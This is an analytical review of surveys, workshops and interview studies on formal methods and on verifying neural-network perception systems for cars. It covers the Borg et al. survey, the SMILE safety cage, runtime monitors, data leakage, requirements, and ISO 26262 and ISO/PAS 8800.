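Gleirscher and Marmsoler argue that most respondents are free not to use formal methods, so those who plan to use them presumably find them useful. That is plausible, but some may plan to use them because they enjoy it. Asked what else motivated them, one respondent wrote "The beauty of mathematics" and another "It is a hard problem". Respondents with more experience of a technique were also more likely to plan to use it again. Gleirscher and Marmsoler suggest that experience leads people to see a technique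 as more useful, but people who disliked a technique probably dropped it early, which would produce the same pattern.

I think the argument about ease of use is weaker, because the least motivated respondents chose "tough" less often than motivated ones did, and experienced people chose it more often than newcomers. If "tough" meant "this puts me off", the least motivated should have chosen it most. The ratings may largely reflect how well people know the problems. They also lack a point of comparison, since nobody rated the difficulty of testing a large system by conventional means.

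A more cautious reading is that people who already use formal methods mostly plan to continue, and know the weaknesses well. It does not follow that their companies will use more formal methods, and finding out how many people acted on their plans would require a second survey of the same people.

### The dispute over non-users

On 25 October 2017, Gleirscher (2017) posted the questionnaire link on the System Safety mailing list under the subject line *Use of Formal Methods*. About fourteen responses and some criticism arrived that day.

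Pont (2017), who develops safety-related control systems, replied in the thread that he didn't use formal methods and assumed his views would be of no value to the survey. Bennett (2017) had completed the questionnaire but found it tedious to answer irrelevant questions after the first one had established that he was also a non-user. Derek Jones (2017) then objected that a survey which non-users cannot complete is a way of "removing pesky outliers" to make the results look better. Buday (2017), an academic supporter of formal methods, concluded that he was excluded as well.

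Gleirscher apologised that the questionnaire had no conditional questions to let non-users skip ahead. He said that it was not meant to promote formal methods and that he also wanted to know why people chose not to use them. He welcomed outliers, but said that answers from people with at least some experience, good or bad, were even more important.

Jones was wrong about the mechanism, because Bennett had already shown that non-users could complete the form by ticking options such as "no experience" and "not at all". The published copy of the questionnaire begins with a statement that respondents need no previous knowledge of formal methods, and its notes list the options non-users should tick before moving on. Non-users still have to go through pages of questions about something they don't do.

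By Gleirscher and Marmsoler's broadest count, 212 of the 216 respondents had used formal methods in some way, if only as students. They acknowledge that recruiting through expert channels may explain why so few respondents had no experience, and they list bias towards specific groups as a major threat to the survey's validity. They also believe that the advertisement attracted some critics. One respondent's comment that formal methods are "impractical for most systems" suggests it did, but a few critical comments don't show how many other critics saw the link and ignored it.

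Jones replied that the aims sounded worthwhile and asked what someone has to do to count as using formal methods. The number of non-users in the results depends on the answer. Four respondents were non-users by the broadest definition of use, 19 said they had never used formal methods in any role, and 36 had never used them in any application domain.

### Asking 130 specialists

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) avoided the problem of non-users by inviting only specialists. To mark the 25th anniversary of a conference on formal methods in industry, the organisers listed 230 prominent specialists, cut the list to 170, and received answers from 130, including three Turing Award winners. The median respondent spent 56 minutes on the 30 questions. The 76% response rate makes the survey a good guide to what leading specialists thought, but it does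 not show how well they represent ordinary engineers. The organisers also collected no information about respondents' jobs, so readers cannot separate the industrial specialists from the academics.

The first question was whether it is possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods. About 62% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while 38% answered "probably" or "definitely". More than a third of these formal methods specialists therefore thought that at least some trustworthy systems could be designed without them. Part of the disagreement was about words. Garavel and colleagues observe that "probably not" from someone thinking of complex systems and "probably" from someone thinking of simple ones may express the same opinion. The questionnaire's welcome page defined formal methods, but the comments still showed at least four interpretations of the term, ranging from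 any use of mathematics in computing to full mathematical proof only. If specialists differ this much even when given a definition, the answers of Gleirscher and Marmsoler's more mixed group probably differ at least as much.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler did not ask about machine learning, though one respondent complained that hype about AI leads decision makers in other directions. Garavel and colleagues grouped their questions under five themes (an assessment of formal methods, research, industry, education and the future), none devoted to machine learning. They mention in their introduction that many engineers with expertise in formal methods were being moved to work on AI.

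## Swedish automotive workshops and a 49-person survey on deep learning, 2017

A Swedish group was finishing a survey on machine learning in August 2017, as Gleirscher and Marmsoler opened their larger one on formal methods. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports the answers from 49 people, together with six workshops and a review of 64 papers. The work was part of SMILE, a project run by the research institute RISE with Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo, and the engineering firms QRTECH and Semcon. SMILE dealt mainly with deep neural networks, which have many layers, and their use in interpreting camera images. Formal methods came up only as one of five possible ways to verify such networks.

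### Six workshops and an animal detector

The industry partners met about once a month. As a concrete example for discussion, the researchers used a detector that decides only whether a camera image contains an animal. The car may hit an animal that the detector misses, or brake suddenly for one that isn't there and be hit from behind.

Most of the discussions returned to robustness. Borg and colleagues use the engineering definition, the degree to which a component works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Workshop participants usually used the word to mean "something you can trust". Both meanings differ from the narrow pixel-level property that verification tools can prove. Borg and colleagues recommend a separate study of what the car industry means by the term.

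The participants agreed that a network cannot be robust without carefully chosen training data, but had open questions about how to choose it. A truck's camera sits higher than a car's, for instance, so it was unclear how far AB Volvo could reuse images recorded from cars. One suggestion was to train first on simulated images, then on public datasets, and finally on images from the region where the vehicle would drive. The participants also saw a need to measure how well training data matches the conditions on the road.

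Borg and colleagues describe their workshop research as ad hoc and hard to replicate. They don't report how many people attended or how many held each view. Four of the ten authors worked for AB Volvo or QRTECH, so the researchers were not fully independent of the companies they studied. The workshops are good evidence of which questions concerned these companies, but not of how common those questions were at other carmakers.

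### Four questions about ISO 26262

ISO 26262 ties the amount of verification to the risk. For each hazard, engineers judge how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how badly people could be hurt. These judgments determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest practices for D. Functions below A need only the company's normal quality management. A team can rate the hazards of an animal detector without knowing how it works inside, but the workshops raised questions that nobody could answer about the software practices that the rating then requires.

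The participants did not know whether a neural network counts as a software unit, the smallest piece of software that engineers test on its own, or as a component, which can contain several units. This matters because many of the required techniques apply to units. Henriksson's thesis *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (2020), written partly in collaboration with the SMILE researchers, cites a count of 75 techniques in the standard's part on software, 34 of which apply to units. Most of the 34 make code easier to understand. If a team calls its network a unit, it has to carry out reviews that reveal almost nothing about the weights. If the team calls it a component, they have to decide what the units are, and there is usually no requirement to test a single layer or neuron against.

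Test coverage raised a similar problem. ISO 26262 calls for complete coverage, and the participants asked what that would mean for a network, since tests can easily cover all of its code. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. But in a network with only the neuron max(0, 2a − b), a test with both inputs at 0.5 activates the neuron and gives an output of 0.5. This one test achieves 100% neuron coverage without showing that the output can reach 2.

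Another question was whether engineers could treat misclassifications like hardware failures. ISO 26262 sets targets for how often hardware may fail at random, but treats software faults as mistakes that engineers should prevent or remove. Every realistic perception network makes some errors, so a target rate seems a better fit.

The standard's targets are demanding, though. For ASIL D, the suggested target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the same target would allow fewer than one dangerous misclassification in about ten trillion images. Most misclassifications are harmless because the next image usually corrects them, so the requirement for a single image could be much looser.

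A more basic objection is that a network's errors are systematic, unlike the random failures of worn-out parts. A trained network that no longer changes will make the same error every time it receives the same image. If the training data contained few moose at dusk, the detector may miss most moose at dusk. A second copy of the hardware protects the car against a failed chip, but a second copy of the network would make the same errors as the first.

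Finally, the participants asked which measure of accuracy should go into the requirements. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice because if 10 of 10,000 test images contain an animal, a detector that never reports one is 99.9% accurate. Engineers would need separate limits for missed animals and false alarms, and somebody would have to decide how many needless emergency stops are acceptable for each collision avoided.

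Borg and colleagues conclude that addressing this gap requires new standards, not just an update to ISO 26262. The first edition of ISO 21448 followed in 2019, although RISE's *SMILE III*, which describes a later project in the series, notes that it covered what engineers should do but not how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came out in 2024. The workshop questions therefore reflect the situation in 2017, and engineers today would have more standards to consult.

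### The safety cage

The participants strongly encouraged the researchers to pursue a safety cage. The design they discussed works as follows:

1. The camera image goes to the network and also to the cage.
2. The cage carries out novelty detection, meaning that it estimates how much the image differs from the images used in training. Many detectors express this as an anomaly score.
3. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the car uses the network's output.
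4. If the score is above the threshold, the cage switches to a "safe track", a fallback that contains no machine learning. The fallback might reduce the system's functions or bring the car to a stop.
5. Since the fallback is ordinary software, engineers can verify it with the reviews, tests and coverage measures that ISO 26262 already requires.

The cage could also ease the problem with integrity levels. Borg and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to develop the complicated function under normal quality management and hold only the simpler cage to a high ASIL. In *SMILE*, the project's final report, Englund, Borg and Duran (2017) suggest that engineers could verify the cage by traditional means or possibly even prove it correct with formal verification. Such a proof would cover only the cage, which is much easier to verify than the network it guards.

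This plan depends on the cage being simple, which is doubtful when the input is a camera image. Borg and colleagues say they chose the design partly because deep learning was ready to provide the novelty detection. But if the detector is a neural network, or relies on the internal values of the network it monitors, engineers have a second component they cannot verify with conventional methods. Only the fallback uses no machine learning, and it helps only if the detector switches to it in time.

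Novelty detection also does not address errors on familiar images. Borg and colleagues discuss earlier work on classifiers that can decline to answer, which found that such a classifier must decline both when it had too few similar training examples and when it had plenty but the input lies close to the boundary between two classes, such as a dog and a small deer. The cage in the workshops was designed for the first situation, so it would not catch a detector's failure to spot an animal in an ordinary-looking image.

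Setting the threshold is also hard. At 30 images a second, a cage that wrongly rejects 1% of familiar images would raise 18 false alarms a minute, so the car would have to wait for several rejections in a row before reacting. A higher threshold would cause fewer interruptions but let more unfamiliar images through.

Henriksson tested three detectors on four types of network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The unfamiliar inputs came from two other image collections and from random noise. In the thesis's experiments, the risk of letting an unfamiliar image through was as high as 10%. Henriksson notes that a real car would combine several methods, but says the risk still has to come down. Detection generally improved as the networks became more accurate, but the same detector could work considerably better on one network than on another of similar accuracy. A manufacturer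 that retrains its network would therefore need to test the cage again, even if the network's accuracy hadn't changed.

Later SMILE projects built the cage. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the work, reports in its summary *SMILE II* that the team had demonstrated two versions in a simulator by 2019 and that Volvo considered the approach promising for a problem that was still unsolved. The next project produced SMIRK, a prototype emergency brake. According to *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), its cage prompts the driver to take over when it rejects an image. That makes sense for a driver assistance system, where the driver should be watching the road anyway. But code reviews and coverage measures can't verify a human fallback, and a driverless car would need a different one.

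### What the 64 papers proposed

The researchers also looked for solutions that academics had proposed, starting from 14 papers and following citations in both directions until they had 64. Of these, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and were mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, which adjust themselves during flight. Another 25 dated from 2013 to 2016 and were mostly about cars. Borg and colleagues recommend that carmakers learn from the aerospace work, which addressed strict software standards a decade earlier.

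Formal methods were the most common type of solution in the papers, with eight proposals, including the verification tool Reluplex. None of the solutions in the review addressed how to specify requirements. This gap is especially serious for formal methods, because a proof can only show that a network meets a written specification. Some workshop participants had asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for safety requirements on neural networks. Borg and colleagues consider low-level requirements that engineers can verify to be one of the greatest challenges, and perception engineers still described similar difficulties in interviews years later.

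### The 49 respondents

The survey ran from 1 July to 31 August 2017. The researchers invited contacts from the wider SMILE network and advertised in LinkedIn groups on safety-critical systems, so this was another convenience sample with no known response rate. Some of the contacts had probably attended a SMILE workshop and already heard the researchers' ideas.

Only 20 of the 49 respondents worked mainly on cars, although the paper's title refers to the automotive industry. Fourteen worked in aerospace, five each in railways and the process industry, and three in government or the military. Most (38) worked in Europe. The most common role was system architect, with 17 people. None called themselves an expert in machine learning. Sixteen could build an ML component alone or with guidance, 25 knew the basic concepts, and eight knew nothing about it.

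Twenty-nine respondents (59%) agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation. The same number agreed that V&V of features relying on machine learning was "recognized as a particularly challenging area" in their organisation, 20 of them strongly. An engineer who found the task very hard could reasonably have disagreed if their employer had not yet thought about it, so the 59% may understate how many respondents found it hard themselves.

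Only ten of the 49 respondents (20%) thought their organisation was well prepared for a future in which such V&V is common. The median answer was "disagree", so at least 25 thought theirs was not well prepared.

Respondents then rated seven challenges from the literature. Robustness came first, with 29 people calling it extremely important, but the workshop participants had used the word so vaguely that it is hard to know what respondents meant by it. Every challenge had a median rating of at least 4 out of 5, including requirements specification, for which the review had found no solutions. People who knew more about machine learning gave higher ratings to the size of the input space and to the difficulty of seeing how a network reaches its output. Gleirscher and Marmsoler similarly found that experienced users of formal methods worried more about scalability than newcomers did.

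### How promising the solutions looked

Borg and colleagues asked how promising respondents found each of the five types of solution. The scale ran from "not at all" (1) through "slightly", "somewhat" and "moderately" to "extremely" (5). The second column below gives the number of proposals of each type in the literature review, and the last column includes "I don't know" answers.

| Type of solution | Proposals in the 64 papers | Median rating | Most common rating | Missing answers |
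| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated test cases | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Formal methods | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Control theory | 7 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Process guidelines | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Probabilistic methods | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The review put simulated test cases in a slightly broader category that covered test case design in general. In the survey, 18 of the 49 people (37%) called simulated test cases extremely promising and 12 (24%) called them moderately promising. Eight people gave no rating, and 44% of the other 41 chose "extremely". Respondents gave their lowest ratings to probabilistic methods, which include calculating how uncertain a network is about its output.

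Borg and colleagues interpret the results as a disagreement between academics, who mostly propose formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods, and practitioners, who would prefer research on simulated test cases. This fits the ratings for probabilistic methods well but seems too strong for formal methods. Respondents preferred simulated test cases, but formal methods had the same median rating of 4, or "moderately promising", the second-highest answer available. With 41 ratings, that median means at least 21 people called formal methods moderately or extremely promising.

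### Comments from respondents

At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked for comments on one of their findings from the literature. Few papers named a lack of transparency as a challenge, yet proposed solutions addressed it more often than any other challenge. Of the sixteen people who replied, eight said the finding did not match their expectations, seven agreed with the finding, and one did neither.

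Some of those who disagreed thought that robustness or requirements specification mattered more. Someone in the car industry mentioned uncertain sensor data, and someone in the process industry mentioned the knowledge gap between companies and regulators, which Davis's aerospace interviewees had also complained about. Three people said that the main problem with machine learning was its non-determinism. But a network that has stopped learning normally gives the same output for the same input, so they may have meant that nobody can predict what it will do with a new input. Another respondent wrote of the "end of predictability".

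Other comments supported the idea of a safety cage. An automotive architect expected any self-driving system to operate within "guard rails", so didn't think the huge number of possible inputs would be the main challenge. An experienced aerospace manager wrote that a wrong classification is a hazard and "the system must be prepared for it". A railway tester was more concerned about how investigators would trace the cause of a failure.

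None of the comments that Borg and colleagues report mentions formal methods, so the comments don't explain why respondents rated these methods as they did.

### Promising, but for whom and compared with what?

The survey included no questions about whether respondents used or had tried formal methods, or what stopped them, so it provides no evidence about adoption. The paper reports how much respondents knew about machine learning, but not how much they knew about formal methods.

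Unlike the earlier studies, Borg and colleagues define formal methods as approaches to "mathematically prove that some specification holds". This excludes most of the simple bug-finding tools that Gleirscher and Marmsoler accepted, so Borg's respondents rated a narrower and more demanding set of techniques.

Respondents who considered test specification an important challenge also tended to rate formal methods as promising, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Perhaps engineers who struggle to write test cases for a network like the idea of a proof that covers every input. But this was the only strong correlation among the 35 possible pairs of a challenge and a solution, so it may be due to chance. Test specification was also the last challenge on the list and formal methods the first solution, so some respondents may have repeated their previous answer.

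Borg and colleagues say they will discuss the main threats to validity, but the paper contains no such discussion. The most important threats are probably the small convenience sample and the mixture of industries. The paper doesn't break down the results by industry, so the ratings could hide a disagreement between the 20 automotive and 14 aerospace respondents, who work under different standards and have had different experience with formal methods.

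Borg later faced the choice between testing and formal verification in practice, as one of the developers of SMIRK. The team followed a published process for assuring ML components that accepts both as evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* explains that the team used only testing because it was substantially more mature for their kind of network. This was a single research team and not a sample of industry, but it gave a reason for its choice, which the survey did not ask the 49 practitioners to do.

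## Interviews with teams building perception systems for cars, 2023 to 2026

None of the 49 respondents to Borg and colleagues' survey considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Later researchers, most of them also in western Sweden, interviewed people who train, test and buy perception networks about how they set requirements, choose data, monitor networks and work with suppliers. None of the studies was designed to investigate formal methods.

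### Which papers share interviews

Three papers draw on the same interviews with 19 people, held between December 2021 and April 2022 in a project called Precog. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* covers what the participants said about requirements. Habibullah, Gay and colleagues added the participants' views on quality and software engineering in a longer journal version. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, covered data, annotation and suppliers.

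Heyn, Knauss and two colleagues conducted ten interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). The four extended that paper in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2024). Two of them also wrote a student thesis, *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (2023), which probably uses the same interviews.

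Three newer papers report their own interviews. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) covers test data that overlaps with training data. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) covers requirements that go out of date. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) covers requirements for data annotation, which is marking and labelling the objects in each image.

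| Interviews | People | Roles | Organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precog | 19, in seven sessions | Eight engineers or developers, five product owners, two architects, two data scientists, a manager, a compliance officer | Three vehicle manufacturers, a supplier, an annotation company |
| Runtime monitors | 10 | Developers, a data scientist, a requirements engineer, a safety manager, two academics | Five companies, two of them automotive |
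| Babu and colleagues | 10 | Two system designers, six people who handle data or build and test networks, two verification engineers | Two teams at one carmaker |
| Saeeda and Abraham | 16 | 13 practitioners, three researchers | 13 companies according to the text, 11 in the list of interviewees |
| *RE for AI in Practice* | 14 company interviews and five researchers | Data annotation and AI development | Six companies, four research institutes |

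The studies drew repeatedly on the same few Swedish companies, so some people may have taken part in more than one. Only one of the 19 Precog participants was a test engineer and only one a system safety engineer, so most comments on verification come from people whose main job was neither. Most sessions were group interviews. The researchers noted that opinions within them were rather harmonious, but people may hesitate to contradict colleagues in front of outsiders.

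The Precog researchers presented their findings at a workshop in April 2022, but the papers report different attendance. Heyn and colleagues count 25 participants, five of whom had been interviewed. The requirements paper gives roughly 20, many of them interviewees. The share of interviewees matters because people who approve a summary of their own statements add little new evidence.

### Checking by statistics

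The Precog teams mostly judged a driving system by its results over many scenarios. One participant described running millions of scenarios from a database, measuring safety, performance and comfort, and analysing the results statistically. The teams evaluated the networks themselves with standard measures such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. One participant wondered whether 100% recall would be good enough if precision were only 50%.

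A participant working on automated driving described starting with a rough set of requirements and developing them as road tests showed how the vehicle ought to behave. This is sensible when nobody can write down the right behaviour in advance, but a team that adjusts a requirement to fit its test results needs fresh tests to show that the system meets it.

The teams relied on simulation, especially for scenarios too dangerous to stage, but several participants doubted its value as safety evidence. One did not believe that synthetic camera or lidar data was realistic enough for validation, and said that proving it was would probably take more real data than validating without synthetic data. Another could not see how to argue that simulator results would hold on the road. In 2017, Borg and colleagues' respondents had rated simulated test cases as the most promising solution. The two views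 are compatible, because a simulator can reveal faults even if nobody can show that a clean result carries over to real traffic.

Two of Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees described different rules for accepting a new version of a network. A solution architect at Volvo estimated accuracy in every scenario and took the worst result. A machine learning engineer at Cruise accepted a decline in one area if an improvement elsewhere was more important. If a new version found 99% of pedestrians in daylight instead of 97%, but 94% in rain instead of 95%, the architect's rule would favour the old version, but the engineer could accept the new one if the improvement in daylight was more important.

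### From "never miss a pedestrian" to a training image

An interviewee who developed vision systems told Heyn and colleagues that customers typically ask for a system that should "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". The engineer then has to break this down into feasible requirements for each component. Across all seven Precog sessions, 17 of the 19 participants discussed this kind of breakdown. The participants could not disclose their real targets, so the figures in the following example are invented.

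A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop for a pedestrian, plus 10 metres for a half-second delay before the brakes act. The perception system therefore has to detect the pedestrian at least 50 metres away. Participants regarded work at the vehicle level as fairly ordinary engineering. One gave the example of a top-level requirement that the car collide with an object no more than once in a billion hours.

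Engineers decide how often the whole perception system may miss a pedestrian at 50 metres and divide this allowance among the sensors. One participant described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel so that they are unlikely to all miss the same person. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in conditions in which the radar also misses the pedestrian, the rate rises a hundredfold to one in 10,000. Participants therefore recommended redundant components that use different methods and, ideally, different datasets. Another participant pointed out that extra sensors and computers cost money and drain the battery.

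The camera's share of the allowance becomes a target for the network, such as finding 99.9% of pedestrians at 50 metres. One participant could work out roughly what accuracy a function needed, so this step is still possible, but others were unsure what number would be good enough.

Problems begin when engineers have to decide which pedestrians the dataset should contain. A participant from the annotation company asked how to tell whether a dataset had enough children and enough variety among them. Six of the ten people in the monitor study also said that requirements for variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

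Testing a pedestrian-detection network across conditions is hard because each added factor multiplies the number of examples needed. Four kinds of weather, three light levels, five age groups and four degrees of concealment make 240 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in one combination, engineers need about 300 test examples without a miss, or 72,000 for all 240. If they also distinguish ten kinds of clothing, the total rises to 720,000. Nobody can prove that clothing was the right factor to add or that ten kinds are enough.

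Annotators draw a box around each pedestrian and choose a label. One participant could derive how accurate the network needed to be, but not how precise the boxes needed to be, because that depends on how the software works. For example, the software might estimate distance from the height of the box. With a typical camera, a person 1.7 metres tall might be 34 pixels high at 50 metres, and if the box is two pixels too short, the estimate becomes 53 metres. If a radar measures the distance instead, the same two pixels hardly matter. Developers have to translate the software's requirements into requirements for the boxes, and the participant said things easily get lost between so many translations.

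Interviewees worried more about inconsistent labels than about imprecise pixels. One had seen hundreds of annotators interpret the same specification differently, so the same type of object was labeled as different classes in different images. Participants in the workshop ranked annotation consistency as the most pressing annotation problem, but by only one vote. Heyn and colleagues report that it received 16% of 31 votes, or five, while three other problems received four each and pixel precision received none.

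When a vehicle function performed badly, participants found it hard to tell which module was responsible, or whether the modules worked individually but not together. One participant warned that slightly faulty inputs to a network can completely degrade the whole system.

One participant thought it necessary to link the quality of the vehicle function to numerical requirements on perception. Another would not start that way, believing that requirements could never capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle. Manufacturers also had trouble writing contracts for something they could not specify in advance. One manufacturer had chosen suppliers partly for their willingness to make changes without reopening commercial negotiations.

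### When the test images are not new

Babu and colleagues asked ten people at a carmaker about data leakage, which occurs when a network has already seen the test images, or close copies of them, during training. A test score such as 99.9% is not meaningful if this has happened. Three of the five authors work at Volvo Cars, though the paper does not name the carmaker.

One engineer described causing a leak by pooling images from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. Random splitting is standard for unrelated images, but neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical. Both neighbours of a validation image are also in the validation set only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the other 91% of validation images have a near-copy in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising scenes from the training set, and may do much worse on a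 new road.

The engineers' usual remedy was to split the data by time and place, so that each drive stayed within one set. Some also used CLIP, a pre-trained network that converts each image into a list of numbers, to look for images with similar lists. One engineer had found a case that would be hard to catch this way, in which vehicles had driven through the same location in opposite directions and their images looked different. GPS data can reveal such overlaps.

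Others became suspicious when results looked too good to be true. Such suspicion probably catches large leaks, such as one that produces a high score in a scenario with hardly any training data, but a leak that raises recall from 93% to 95% would attract little attention.

All six people who handled data or built and tested networks were familiar with leakage. The two designers and two verification engineers could not recall encountering a specific case, and one designer did not consider leakage at all because it arises later in development. Verification engineers are supposed to provide an independent check, so it would be worrying if they accepted a dataset that the developers had split badly. The study included only two verification engineers, so this remains a possibility to investigate.

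The leaks reported from industry were all found in feasibility studies or pilots, well before production. Babu and colleagues infer that the company's safeguards work once a system moves towards integration. The evidence for this is weak, because interviewees could describe only the leaks that somebody had found.

### Why runtime monitors are hard to specify

Engineers who cannot fully specify or test a network can add a runtime monitor, such as the safety cage that participants in the Swedish workshops favoured. But somebody then has to specify the monitor, and Heyn and colleagues asked their ten interviewees what makes that difficult.

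The first obstacle was defining suitable measures and limits for a monitor, which five interviewees struggled to do. An obvious measure is the confidence score a network attaches to each detection, but interviewees did not know how it related to correct behaviour. Suppose a monitor accepts only detections with a score above 0.9. To find out what this threshold means, engineers have to collect many detections with scores near 0.9 and count how many are correct. The proportion could be nine in ten or six in ten, and it applies only to conditions like those in the data. If the network misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no detection for the monitor to check.

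Engineers normally decide where to place checks by working out how a fault in one component could cause a failure elsewhere. Four interviewees said they could not do this for a network because they saw only its inputs and outputs. This was partly for commercial reasons, as one interviewee's supplier did not want to reveal the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictive protection of intellectual property. That would help the buyer get access to the network's internal values, but it would not make the weights understandable, so the buyer might end up with the same difficulties as the supplier.

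The car's computer also limits the monitor. At 30 images a second, the system has about 33 milliseconds to process each image. If the network takes 28 milliseconds, the monitor has about five left. One interviewee suggested running the monitor on a separate device.

A monitor can also reject correct detections. If a network finds 98% of pedestrians and the monitor accepts 97% of those detections, the car responds to only about 95% of pedestrians. The interviewee who raised this problem agreed that a monitor improves safety coverage, but said it reduces the whole system's performance.

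Another interviewee objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the network to the monitor. This arrangement is attractive because ISO 26262 suits conventional code better than networks, but engineers must then show that a fault in the network cannot disturb the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory. Heyn and colleagues suggest dividing the safety requirements between the two, which could allow a simpler and faster monitor. The network and its training data would then need their own safety requirements, which brings back the problem of the broken chain.

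Five of the eight quotations in the paper's results on monitors come from one interview about automated driving, so the study is better evidence that these difficulties exist than that they are common. Some of its interviewees also did not work on cars.

### Requirements that go out of date

Between March and June 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed people about how requirements change. They use "requirements debt" to mean the build-up of incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team will have to sort out later.

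A camera upgrade can change what a requirement covers without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a requirement covers pedestrians at least 34 pixels high, and the old camera shows a person at 34 pixels from 50 metres away. A new camera with twice the resolution shows the same person at 34 pixels from 100 metres away. The requirement now covers twice the distance, and the old test results no longer show whether the system meets it.

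Saeeda and Abraham write that retraining can change what a network does while the specification stays the same. Teams can also postpone recalibration after a sensor change, or release software faster than they can validate it. An engineering manager at the supplier Aptiv said that Euro NCAP safety tests had begun to vary by country, so companies may have to maintain several versions of a requirement.

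The mechanisms are plausible, but the paper gives no figures for how many people described each. Nine of its 23 attributed quotations come from the three researchers. Many quotations describe a trend, such as better sensors or a future move to quantum computing, to which Saeeda and Abraham add the debt that might result. They state that participants described deferred validation, gaps in documentation and failures of traceability, but the printed quotations contain few concrete examples. The study does not measure how much debt the companies have.

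### How a network enters a safety case

The Precog participants expected to build a modular safety case for a vehicle, with a separate argument for each component, including the ML components. Much of the evidence for a network would be documentation of how engineers selected and annotated the data, which datasets they used to train it, and why they made each design decision.

Suppliers often hold this information. One participant described integrating a supplier's safety argument into the vehicle's safety case after detailed joint reviews. Another said that a manufacturer could not simply believe a supplier, because it might have to prove in court that it had exercised due diligence. But suppliers normally show their internal work only at on-site reviews. A participant had asked suppliers of satellite positioning for studies to support their safety claims but had never received any, and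 described choosing a supplier as a leap of faith.

Good records are necessary, but they mainly show that the team worked carefully. A manufacturer could trace every image to its source and still not know whether the network detects children at dusk. Finding out requires test results, which depend on the same unsettled questions about variety and leakage. One participant said that safety cases for driving automation were not yet well defined.

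In *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning*, Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023) asked leading experts from regulators and industry worldwide how authorities should deal with vehicles that change their driving behaviour after entering service. The experts strongly supported requiring developers to produce a safety case and requiring operators to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use. They also strongly supported allowing changes within boundaries that a regulator has approved in advance, but disagreed about whether a human should oversee each change.

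The experts expected such boundaries to be hard to define, and doubted that regulators could easily develop and keep the necessary expertise. The Precog interviews suggest that defining the boundaries is a serious problem, because engineers who cannot specify how much variety a fixed network's training data needs would find it at least as hard to specify how much a network may safely change.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

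One Precog participant listed ISO/PAS 8800 among forthcoming standards. ISO published it in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO, it focuses on machine learning and describes properties that companies can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

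Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, explains the main requirements in a worked example for the British standards body BSI. The development team must:

- define the inputs that the AI system will receive, which in the example means both the driving conditions and the format of the images;
- trace each safety requirement to a source, such as a vehicle-level requirement, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance;
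- justify its choice of AI technology, and argue that its design and development measures are effective;
- report any requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs;
- refine the requirements as development and testing reveal more.

The last two suit how the interviewees worked. A team that finds its detector unreliable in snow can report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then restrict automated driving in snow.

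Hawkins's example is a network that detects stop signs. Engineers start with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving. They then consider how many signs the car will encounter, how many images it needs for a decision, and how far away it must start braking. They conclude that the network must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The network must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

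As the Precog participants said, engineers can derive a requirement for the network from one for the vehicle, but the result needs careful wording. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a network could meet the 95% target by recognising 19 signs in every frame and missing the twentieth every time, so the team would need a separate limit for each sign. A companion requirement, that the network shall not falsely detect a sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", does not make clear whether 99% is the network's confidence or how often it is right.

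There is little evidence yet of how companies use the document. Saeeda and Abraham began their interviews three months after it was published, but their paper discusses ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and does not mention the document. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

### One mention of formal methods

One Precog participant did mention a formal method. Asked about verification, this person told Habibullah and colleagues that there was some research on verifying neural networks, "like abstract interpretation", but did not claim to use it. Interval arithmetic, used earlier to prove the bounds on a single neuron, is a simple form of abstract interpretation. The participant then moved on to safety engineering measures: limiting the scope of the network, adding a redundant pipeline and monitoring the algorithm.

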